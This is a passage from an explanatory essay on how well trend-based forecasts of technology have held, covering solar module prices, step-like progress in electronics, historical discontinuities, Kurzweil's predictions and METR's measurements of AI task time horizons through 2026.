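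The choice of formula would matter more if production slowed. Way and colleagues mention some evidence that technologies keep improving at the same rate after their markets saturate, which would favour Moore's law. They still use Wright's law for their main forecasts, because it allows greater effort to have a greater effect.

### A solar forecast from 2013

Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast of future solar module prices. Modules cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, and they allowed for autocorrelation. Their middle forecast for 2025 is about 25 cents per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95 per cent range from about 5 cents to $1.25.

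The solar industry's roadmap put the actual price at about 9 cents at the end of 2025, or roughly 7 cents in 2013 dollars. This is within the range but close to the bottom. The model gave only about a one in twenty chance of a price that low. Its middle forecast doesn't reach that level until the late 2030s.

Wright's law would not have given a much better forecast, even to someone who knew how much production would grow. If cumulative production grew by 27 per cent a year and each doubling lowered the price by 23 per cent, the forecast for 2025 would have been about 28 cents. Part of the error may be temporary, because of the recent price war. But even at twice their actual price, modules would have been much cheaper than the middle forecast.

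Farmer and Lafond's rougher forecast of how quickly the world would adopt solar power erred in the opposite direction. Solar energy had grown by 42.5 per cent a year between 1983 and 2013, while total energy use grew by 2.6 per cent. If both trends continued, solar would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. Farmer and Lafond cautioned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and gave no range of error. Installed capacity has since grown by about 27 per cent a year. At that rate, their calculation gives a share of about 4 per cent in 2027.

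A forecaster who trusted the past trends in solar production and price would have overestimated both. This fits poorly with Wright's law, under which lower production should mean higher costs.

The earlier solar forecast by Nagy and colleagues shows how quickly uncertainty grows. Using data up to 2009, they expected electricity from household solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical range of error from 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a range from 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range is 4 times the bottom after eleven years and nearly 30 times the bottom after twenty-one.

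Way and colleagues applied Wright's law to solar, wind, batteries and hydrogen electrolysers. They made forecasts from a series of past dates, using actual figures for later production. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the forecasts' 95 per cent ranges. The forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate because the record was short and volatile, but their ranges were wide enough to allow for the larger errors.

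Way and colleagues predict that solar electricity will cost between about $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050, assuming a rapid move away from fossil fuels. Their data end in 2020. The low module prices of 2025 don't directly test this forecast, because the cost of electricity also includes installation and interest on loans. The 20-fold range is very uncertain, but even its top is well below the roughly $100 they give for many energy sources today.

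### Official projections and expert judgement

Many official projections for solar power did much worse than simple trends. Climate researchers compare policies using large computer models of the energy system and the economy. Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections, from nine teams using such models, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and none reached 6 per cent. The cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year.

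A cost that falls by 2.6 per cent a year is 23 per cent lower after ten years. At 6 per cent a year it is 46 per cent lower, and at 15 per cent a year it is 80 per cent lower. The teams even published their projections in 2014, when part of the decade was already over. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, also repeatedly projected costs that were too high, even in its scenarios with the fastest technical progress. By contrast, Way and colleagues report that a 2010 forecast based simply on Wright's law came much closer to the actual 2020 cost.

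The modellers call their figures projections rather than forecasts, because they depend on assumptions about policy. In their models, cheap technologies attract more investment, which makes them cheaper still, so solar power could take over implausibly fast. To prevent this, many modellers limited how quickly it could grow or set a minimum cost. Costs have since fallen below many of these minimums. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for the minimums, and point out that such limits always make solar power look more expensive.

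Some experts still think that cost floors are possible. In 2021, when a polysilicon shortage had raised solar prices, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz, "There could be floors these prices smash into on their way down." A floor set by the cost of materials is reasonable in principle, and the cost of silver could set one for solar cells. But modellers have set floors too high so often that they would need good evidence for any new one.

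The same projections were more accurate for fossil fuels and other mature technologies. Assuming that costs will stay about the same is right for most technologies, but it was a mistake for solar power, whose costs had already been falling for decades.

Experts make similar mistakes when researchers ask them directly. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) checks experts' forecasts for six energy technologies, and forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law, against actual costs in 2019. The forecasts started from several past dates. The ranges from the two laws contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the laws' middle forecasts were also closer to it.

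Experts' forecasts fail partly because experts are overconfident. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that actual costs too often fall outside the ranges experts give. Meng and colleagues also found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models for costs in 2030. Social pressure may contribute. Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 per cent fall in costs over ten years, which is how much the cost of solar systems fell between 2010 and 2020.

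Experts are sometimes too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

The two laws did better than the experts, but both underestimated progress for almost all of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to widespread changes in the energy sector, including new policies, that made costs fall faster than before. One of the researchers, Laura Díaz Anadón, cautioned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that they had studied a single period and a set of related technologies. A policy that helps solar power often helps batteries too, so the six results amount to fewer than six independent tests of the laws. In Farmer and Lafond's broader sample, the long-range errors were overestimates of progress.

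None of these methods works for a technology that has no record yet. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2024 paper by Sievert and colleagues, proposes an alternative. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each part has to be customised for its site, rather than to forecast the technology's cost. They then looked up the learning rates of existing technologies with similar features. When they applied the method to onshore wind, solar modules and concentrated solar power (which uses mirrors to collect heat), 83 to 100 per cent of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. But the histories of all three technologies were already known, which may have influenced the experts' ratings.

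## Steps, stalls and reversals within long-run trends

A ten-year forecast can be accurate even if the technology hardly improved in most of those years. The cost of sequencing DNA, for example, stayed nearly flat for years between steep falls. If most technologies improve like this, a long-run trend is a poor way to predict the next year's progress.

### Advances in electronic components

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, looked for such steps in about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. They treated each measurable property of a type of component, such as the clock speed of memory chips, as a separate capability. A capability's frontier in a given year is the level that only about the best 1 per cent of that year's products reach, or an earlier year's level if that was better. They counted a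 year as an advance if the frontier improved by more than a factor of 1.26 (0.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale).

They picked 29 capabilities by hand and found 63 episodes of advance, meaning unbroken runs of one or more such years. Of these, 49 (77.8 per cent) lasted a single year. The share stayed between 72 and 83 per cent with thresholds anywhere from 1.12-fold to twofold.

They also examined 73 three-year windows, each beginning with an advance. On average, the first year supplied 79.3 per cent of the window's total gain, measured in logarithms, compared with a third under perfectly steady progress. But a window that has to begin with an advance will usually have a large first share. If equal steps arrived at random, one every four years on average, the first year of such windows would supply about 80 per cent of the gain.

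Chance alone would also produce mostly single-year episodes if advances are rare. In a larger sample of 204 capabilities, advances occurred in 11 per cent of the yearly observations. If every year had an independent 11 per cent chance of an advance, 89 per cent of episodes would last one year, a higher share than in the hand-picked sample. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ. M'Hamdi and Jeong say that inferring a special mechanism from their figures would require comparing them with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

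Their definition of the frontier also makes progress look more step-like. The frontier can never fall, so one unusually good year creates a step, followed by a plateau until other products catch up. Where years of data are missing, several years of gains can also appear as one step. Even so, not every capability moved in steps; memory clock speeds, for instance, rose fairly gradually.

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis reported a similar pattern in 2005. They studied 14 technologies from four markets and found that performance rose in steps, with little improvement in between, instead of following a single S-curve. They and two colleagues later built a forecasting model on this idea in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012). The model uses a technology's own history and the histories of other technologies to estimate how long its performance will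 stay flat and how far it will then jump.

Sood and colleagues tested the model on 25 technologies from six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries, by forecasting the last five years of each record from the earlier data. It forecast better than traditional methods, including S-curve models. Moore's law did not hold for every technology, even within a single market. Steps became smaller and the waits between them longer as more technologies competed in a market, perhaps because they had to share the available money and researchers. The researchers recorded only the best product on sale in each year, so their data leave out any progress among ordinary products.

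### How steps add up to a trend

Steps that arrive at random can still produce exponential growth over long periods. Suppose each step doubles a technology's performance, and a step is equally likely at any time, with one every two years on average. There would then be an average of five steps in ten years, and five steps multiply performance by 32.

The actual number of steps varies. If steps arrive independently and at random, at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For five expected steps, the standard deviation is about 2.2 steps, or a factor of 4.7 if each step is a doubling. Five doublings give 32-fold progress, so one standard deviation either way gives a range from about 7-fold to 150-fold.

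| Years | Expected steps | Progress with that number of steps | Error of one standard deviation | The same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2-fold | 2-fold | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 32-fold | 4.7-fold | 4.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 1,024-fold | 9-fold | 6 |
| 40 | 20 | 1 million-fold | 22-fold | 9 |

The error grows with time, but more slowly than progress does, as in the random-walk model of costs. It is 45 per cent of the expected number of steps after ten years and 22 per cent after forty. On a logarithmic chart, a forty-year record would look like a rather ragged straight line, even though the technology improved only in steps.

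Stalls would be common, with no step in 37 per cent of two-year periods and 14 per cent of four-year periods. It is therefore hard to tell a pause from the end of a trend. Someone who initially thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the trend had just ended should raise that to about 28 per cent after four years without a step, and to about 74 per cent after eight.

Smaller steps make the same average growth much smoother. If each step were a tenth of a doubling, a gain of about 7 per cent, and steps came ten times as often, ten years would still bring 32-fold progress on average. But the typical error would shrink from 4.7-fold to 1.6-fold.

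This gives a way to compare how smooth real trends are. Given Farmer and Lafond's estimates of average rates and volatilities, transistor costs varied about as much as if they had fallen in random steps of 11 per cent, roughly four times a year. Solar module prices varied as much as if they had fallen in steps of 20 per cent, a little over two years apart. Real costs also rise at times, so these steps are not the sizes of actual inventions. But the smaller, more frequent steps for transistors show why their trend looked so regular.

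### Predicting the next advance

M'Hamdi and Jeong tested whether they could predict when each of their 204 capabilities would next advance. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they fitted two models to data from earlier years and used them to estimate each capability's chance of an advance. The first model used only the frontier's level, its recent changes and the time since its last advance. The second added twenty indicators taken from the products on sale, such as how many manufacturers were near the frontier and how fast typical products were improving.

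A model can be scored by how often it gives a higher probability to a capability that went on to advance than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The history model scored 0.54 in 2009 and 0.62 in 2016. Those years may not be typical, since they were the two when adding product data lowered the score most. The average drop across all 19 years was 0.042.

Neither model's probabilities were more accurate than a constant guess. M'Hamdi and Jeong report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an advance as 1 and no advance as 0. Lower scores are better. The history model scored 0.0980 and the model with product data scored 0.1048. Giving every capability the average chance of advancing, 11 per cent, every year would have scored 0.0975, although forecasters could not have known that average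 exactly in advance.

There was also no reliable evidence that a capability became more likely to advance after a long wait. The product data did not include prices, sales or customers' needs, any of which might be a better predictor. For these components, at least, past progress barely helped predict the year of the next large gain. This is consistent with the better results for long-run cost trends, because a forecast of the total gain over ten years doesn't depend on the exact year of each step.

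### Jumps worth a century of progress

Some steps are so large that they break the trend. The research group AI Impacts searched history for such cases to judge whether AI might make a similar jump. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the trend it arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 units is 100 years of progress in five years, so it counts as a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and longer ones "large".

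The group examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. These occurred in 20 of the trends. In many cases, though, the earlier trend was too noisy or too short to extrapolate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes the large jumps that clearly broke a trend to just ten events. The table lists some of them, along with trends that had no jump of ten years or more.

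| Trend | Event | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive power by weight | First nuclear weapons | About 7,000 years |
| Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 years |
| Size of ships | The *Great Eastern* | About 400 years |
| Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | First non-stop flight, 1919 | 351 years |
| Highest temperature of a superconductor | A new ceramic material, 1987 | 140 years |
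| Ratings of chess programs, 1984–2018 | None | – |
| Energy of particle accelerators | None | – |
| Capacity and reach of telecommunications | None | – |

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures are at best an upper limit on how common jumps are in other trends. Even in this sample, large and clear jumps accounted for only about 14 per cent of total progress on average.

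Measuring jumps in years also makes them much easier to find in slow trends. If a technology doubles every two years, an advance has to be 32 times better than the trend to count as a ten-year jump, and about a million billion times better to count as a hundred-year one. If it improves by 0.1 per cent a year, an advance only has to be 11 per cent better to count as a hundred-year jump. The absence of jumps in telecommunications therefore doesn't prove that its progress would have looked smooth to a business planning a few years ahead.

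The size of a jump also depends on the trend researchers compare it with. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was roughly 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warships had been growing along an even steeper curve, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

Some jumps came from steady progress that people could not use until it passed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster after 1903, but they could not set a transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919 at an average speed about four times that of the fastest liners. Grace thinks people following the speed of rockets could have predicted a similar jump when missiles first became able to cross the ocean.

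A jump may also mark the start of faster progress. The rate of improvement changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. The highest superconducting temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but after 1987 it rose by 5.7. Anyone who extended the older trend would have kept underestimating progress. Other jumps led to long stalls. After the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. Apparently nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

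### When costs rise or a capability disappears

A chart of record performance can show steps and stalls but never a decline, even when people lose the use of a technology. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for only about a month in 1858, and the next working one came eight years later. In between, messages crossed the Atlantic by ship again, but the record speed remained that of the telegraph.

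Ordinary products can also get worse on some measure while the best ones do not. Field-programmable gate arrays are chips that customers configure after buying them, and they contain anything from a few to very many logic cells. M'Hamdi and Jeong looked at nine years in which the record number of cells per chip did not rise. In those years, if the largest quarter of the chips on offer is excluded, the typical chip had on average about 36 per cent fewer cells than the year before. Manufacturers may have introduced more small, cheap models, which would lower the typical number of cells without any loss of skill.

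Nuclear power is the best-known technology whose costs rose as the industry gained experience. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of nuclear electricity rose fast enough to double in a little over five years. Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that later American plants of a given design cost more than the first ones. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. Safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of reactor containment buildings.

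Researchers disagree about whether the cost of building nuclear reactors has risen everywhere. Arnulf Grubler argued in 2010 that costs had also risen in France, even though it built standardised reactors in quick succession. In 2016 Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared seven countries and found much milder increases in some of them, and falling costs in South Korea. Grubler and two colleagues objected that this comparison left out the interest builders pay during construction, which is highest for the slowest projects. If the South Korean figures are right, rising costs are not inevitable and may depend on how a country organises construction.

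Nuclear costs can rise even when engineers still know how reactors work. But an industry that stops building for many years can lose experienced workers and suppliers, and part of the higher cost then reflects a real loss of ability.

The recent rise in memory chip prices is different because factories could still make every chip they had made before, and the chips stored just as much data. Prices rose steeply in 2025 and 2026 because demand from AI data centres exceeded what manufacturers could supply. Manufacturers also shifted production towards the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which left less capacity for ordinary memory.

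Buyers still got less performance for their money. On Farmer and Lafond's estimates, the cost of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, falls by about 36 per cent a year over the long run. A tripling of the price would therefore undo about two and a half years of progress. The random-walk model would treat such a rise as permanent, which is too pessimistic if new factories end the shortage. It would likewise be too optimistic to treat price cuts from the recent price war among solar manufacturers as a lasting improvement in how they make modules.

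## What a trend in one measure says about the world

A chart of memory prices shows a definite quantity, the amount of memory a dollar buys. Many other charts of progress plot a score that somebody designed, so whether the curve looks linear or exponential depends partly on the choice of scale.

### One game on three scales

Chess organisations rate players on the Elo scale. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has expected odds of 10^(*D*/400), so every additional 400 rating points multiplies the odds by ten. These odds are the player's expected score divided by the opponent's, where a draw gives each player half a point.

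Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019. The table shows a program that improves at this rate while its opponent stays the same.

| Year | Program's rating minus opponent's | Expected odds | Program's expected share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 | 1% |
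| 10.6 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 21.3 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 31.9 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 42.6 | 800 | 100 | 99% |

All three columns describe the same games. The rating rises linearly, while the odds grow exponentially, doubling every 3.2 years. The share of points follows a logistic curve, so by that measure progress slows as the program approaches a perfect score.

Any steadily rising score can be made exponential by changing its scale. If *y* rises by a constant amount each year, 10^*y* grows by a constant factor. Conversely, taking the logarithm of an exponential gives a straight line. Other changes of scale keep an exponential trend exponential and change only its rate. If the width of a transistor halves every four years, its area halves every two years.

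A unit has a meaning of its own if zero means none and equal amounts add up. A second dollar buys as much as the first, a second hour leaves time to do the same job again, and a second unit of energy runs the same machine for as long as the first. Counts of use, such as passengers or subscribers, also add up. Elo chess ratings do not meet this standard because their zero is arbitrary. If chess organisations added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, no prediction about any game would change, but a rise from 1,000 to 1,100 points (10 per cent) would become a rise from 2,000 to 2,100 (5 per cent). Percentage growth in a rating is therefore meaningless, and the same is true of some of the scores researchers use to compare AI models.

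### Exponential computing, linear results

Thompson and colleagues wanted to know what people had gained from faster computers. They collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and estimated how much results improved with each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Measure of results | Change with ten times the computing | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
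| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | Average error | −0.33 °F | 94% |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | Similarity to the real shape, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration by BP | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | +43 percentage points | 85% |

"The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power" concludes that linear improvement in results, in fields such as weather forecasting and protein folding, takes exponential growth in computing. The protein estimate rests on only five data points, but the weather data are much better. The error in three-day temperature forecasts by the US weather agency NOAA fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Over those 45 years, NOAA's computing power grew by about 50 per cent a year, or roughly a hundred-million-fold in total.

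Forecasters used much of this computing for finer detail. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing. The leading European model's blocks shrank from 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, halving about every eight years. A plot of weather models' resolution would therefore show exponential progress, even though the accuracy of their forecasts improved slowly and steadily.

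In chess, whether exponential growth in computing has produced linear or exponential gains depends on the scale. The gains are linear in Elo points, but every 242 points multiplies the odds of winning by four, so the gains are exponential in odds. The finding of linear gains is more robust for weather forecasting, because a degree has a meaning outside the study.

But even the weather data don't establish a straight line. Thompson and colleagues also fitted curves in which each tenfold increase in computing changes the result by a fixed percentage, and these matched the data about as well. For three-day forecasts, the error falls by about 8 per cent each time. The two curves are similar over the years in the data but lead to very different predictions. Halving the 2017 error would take about 35,000 times as much computing if each tenfold increase reduces the error by the same amount, and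 about 300 million times as much if each reduces it by the same percentage.

The estimates may also overstate the effect of computing power, because software and measurements were improving in the same years. One study that Thompson and colleagues cite found that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer could have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion at the time. Thompson and colleagues attribute the gains to computing mainly because engineers have tested its effect directly, for example by running a forecasting program for longer. Such tests show that more computing helps, but not how much of the past improvement it caused.

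The oil data show that an exponentially growing input may produce no visible gain. If BP's computing power had stayed the same, its success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year as the easier sites ran out. On these estimates, BP had to double its computing power every year to keep its success rate constant, but increased it by about 70 per cent a year. The estimates cover only BP because the data for three other companies were too sparse or unreliable to use.

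### A thousand dollars' worth of computing

Calculations per second per dollar should be a safer measure than a rating, because it is based on time and money. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. This was half the speed he had predicted in 2001 for the same year.

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, the fastest graphics card for gamers in 2023, launched at $1,599. Gaming cards offered more arithmetic per dollar than the data-centre chips companies buy for AI, so the forecast is more likely to pass a test that uses them. The table shows the card's peak speeds, taken from Nvidia's specifications, divided by its launch price.

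| Type of calculation | Trillion operations per second for $1,000 | Forecast divided by actual speed |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.8 | 12,000 |
| 32-bit | 52 | 190 |
| 16-bit | 207 | 48 |
| 4-bit | 826 | 12 |
| 4-bit, if half the numbers are zeros | 1,650 | 6 |

The forecast was too high on every row, but the size of the error depends on the numerical precision, which Kurzweil did not specify. At 16-bit precision, which people mostly used to train AI models in 2023, the forecast was 48 times too high, or about 11 years of progress if price-performance doubles every two years. Counting 4-bit operations makes the forecast look much better, but it changes the unit partway through the trend, because earlier computers generally worked with more precise numbers.

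Other choices matter less. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 lowers each factor by about a third, but the card also needs a computer to run in, which raises the price again. Nvidia counts multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third as two operations, and counting them as one would double every factor. All these figures are peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach.

The figure of 10^16 was Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain, as was the figure in his 2001 forecast. The same appendix gives 10^19 for a simulation that includes the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection. If computing power per dollar doubled every year, that thousandfold difference would delay the $1,000 brain by ten years. The date therefore depends on neuroscience as well as on the price of chips.

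### Scoring the predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made dozens of short predictions about life in 2009, 2019 and later years. People who have scored them disagree widely about how accurate they were.

| Scorer | Predictions | Counted as right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | Correct, or due within a few years | 94% |
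| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Correct, or due within a few years | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
| Luu | A Wikipedia list from several books | True as written | 7% |

The first score comes from *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), a critique in IEEE Spectrum by the science journalist John Rennie. Kurzweil then published a longer review, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), which rated 115 predictions entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong asked volunteers to rate each statement on a five-point scale from true to false. He repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, and 52 per cent of the ratings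 were "false" and 12 per cent fully "true", according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the records of several futurists, went through the list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited as 86 per cent accurate.

Much of the gap comes from how the scorers treated near misses. Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 million billion operations per second by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest one reached about an eighth of that speed, and IBM was building one that would reach the predicted speed in 2012. A critic called the prediction laughably wrong, while Kurzweil said it was off by a few years. They were describing the same error, since an eightfold shortfall is three doublings, or about four years at the usual pace of supercomputers. Luu, by contrast, counted every near miss as a miss, though he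 gave credit for predictions that came true for reasons Kurzweil had not expected.

The scorers also interpreted the same predictions differently. Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly wear computers embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, partly because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their shirts. He also predicted displays that project images onto the eye, and marked that correct because a few such displays existed. He argues that critics pick out his failures and ignore the rest. That is a fair complaint about short lists of mistakes, but it doesn't apply to volunteers who rated every statement.

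The score also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil expected that in 2009 there would be intelligent roads for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true. Someone who counted it as a single prediction would have called it false. If a forecast has three independent parts, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, scoring them separately gives 80 per cent on average, while requiring all three to be right gives 51 per cent.

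Luu objects that Armstrong pooled all the ratings instead of first averaging them for each prediction. By their average scores, only 3 of the 105 predictions for 2019 round to "true", and 32 to "false". But averaging moves any prediction the volunteers disagreed about towards the middle of the scale, so fewer predictions get a clear verdict. Most of the volunteers for 2019 rated every prediction, so the pooled percentages summarise their opinions reasonably well. The objection is stronger for the 2009 predictions, which got only about three ratings each.

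None of these scores shows how much better Kurzweil did than other people would have. Armstrong considers 30 per cent much better than chance, but nobody knows what chance would be for statements like these. Some of the predictions were also easy. The prediction for 2019 that volunteers rated truest was that a human underclass would still be an issue, which has little to do with the law of accelerating returns.

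Volunteers rated 24 per cent of the twenty-year predictions true or weakly true, compared with 42 per cent of the ten-year ones. The two assessments used different statements and different volunteers, so this is only rough evidence that his accuracy fell with time.

### From a trend to a way of life

Kurzweil describes his exponential graphs as perhaps his most important predictions, and said in 2010 that the trends had continued on course. Rennie, writing in IEEE Spectrum, harshly criticizes Kurzweil's predictions for specific dates but calls him "very good on trends". On this view, Kurzweil's mistakes came from guessing what people would do with better technology.

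That explains only some of the failures, because some of the trends were wrong too. Computing power per dollar grew far more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. According to Luu, chip engineers around 2000 widely expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and universities taught this to undergraduates. Kurzweil extended the curve without using what engineers knew about its causes.

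He also misjudged the trend in life expectancy. In 2001 he put the current gain at almost half a year per year and forecast that it would rise to more than a year per year. Luu puts the gain at that time at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Since the gains were steady or shrinking, even a perfect extrapolation would not have produced his forecast.

Other predictions failed even though the technology improved. All the volunteers agreed that five of the predictions for 2019 were false, most of them about virtual reality. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes. Headsets and video calls were available by then, but few people wanted to make phone calls that way.

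Kurzweil also expected most meetings to take place remotely by 2019. The necessary equipment was cheap and common by then, but most people still met in person. Many switched to remote meetings within weeks in 2020 because of the pandemic, which nobody could have predicted from a chart of computing costs.

Patrick Dixon, another futurist in Luu's review, correctly predicted that phone lines would get much cheaper. He concluded that homes would have many of them, but people bought mobile phones instead. A lower price lets people buy more of something but doesn't make them want it, and the price may fall fastest just as something better becomes available. Cost forecasts can be given a known margin of error, as in the hindcasts, but forecasts of how people will live have no comparable record.

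Kurzweil predicted more accurately when the trend nearly determined the outcome. In a book from the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. The ratings of chess programs had been rising for decades, and the champion's rating was public. For the prediction to come true, one company had to build one machine, and nobody else had to buy it or change their habits.

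## How well AI capability trends have held

Chess programs could be rated and matched against a human champion, but most work that people now give AI models has no rating system or champion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead uses a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Enough time has passed to check METR's first forecast from this measure.

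### From timed tasks to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) covers 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so and the longest about 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

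Each model attempted each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted a curve to its results:

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon (the task length at which *p* is one half) and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons at 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter than those at 50 per cent. If the gap is fivefold, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 100 minutes completes 80 per cent of 20-minute tasks and 20 per cent of 500-minute tasks.

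The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent range of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon together.

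### The forecast and what followed

The paper, which first appeared in March 2025, extended the trend to estimate when models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours). The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80 per cent range about two years wide. Progress since 2024 looked faster, and extending only that part of the trend gave 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend because it was based on only seven models.

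They found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity. METR's tracker of new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains why METR does not fit an S-curve to the data. Growth has not slowed, so the data can't show where a ceiling might be, which is the usual problem early in an S-curve.

In January 2026, METR published new estimates from 228 tasks. The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole record, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the change came from the tasks rather than the models, because the old tasks gave 165 days for the period from 2023 and 109 days for the period from 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction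 lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent, or a little over a month of progress at the current pace.

The newest results are in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

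The table shows what earlier trends would have predicted for September 2026, when Astra came out.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025, 110 minutes | 207 days (2019–2025) | 10 hours |
| o3, April 2025, 110 minutes | 143 days (models from 2024) | 21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025, 320 minutes | 196 days (whole record) | 15 hours |
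| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025, 320 minutes | 131 days (since 2023) | 24 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025, 320 minutes | 89 days (since 2024) | 48 hours |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | – | About 40 hours |

After 17 months, the original forecast was too low by a factor of four. Time horizons reached 40 hours about 13 months earlier than it predicted. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks along the way.

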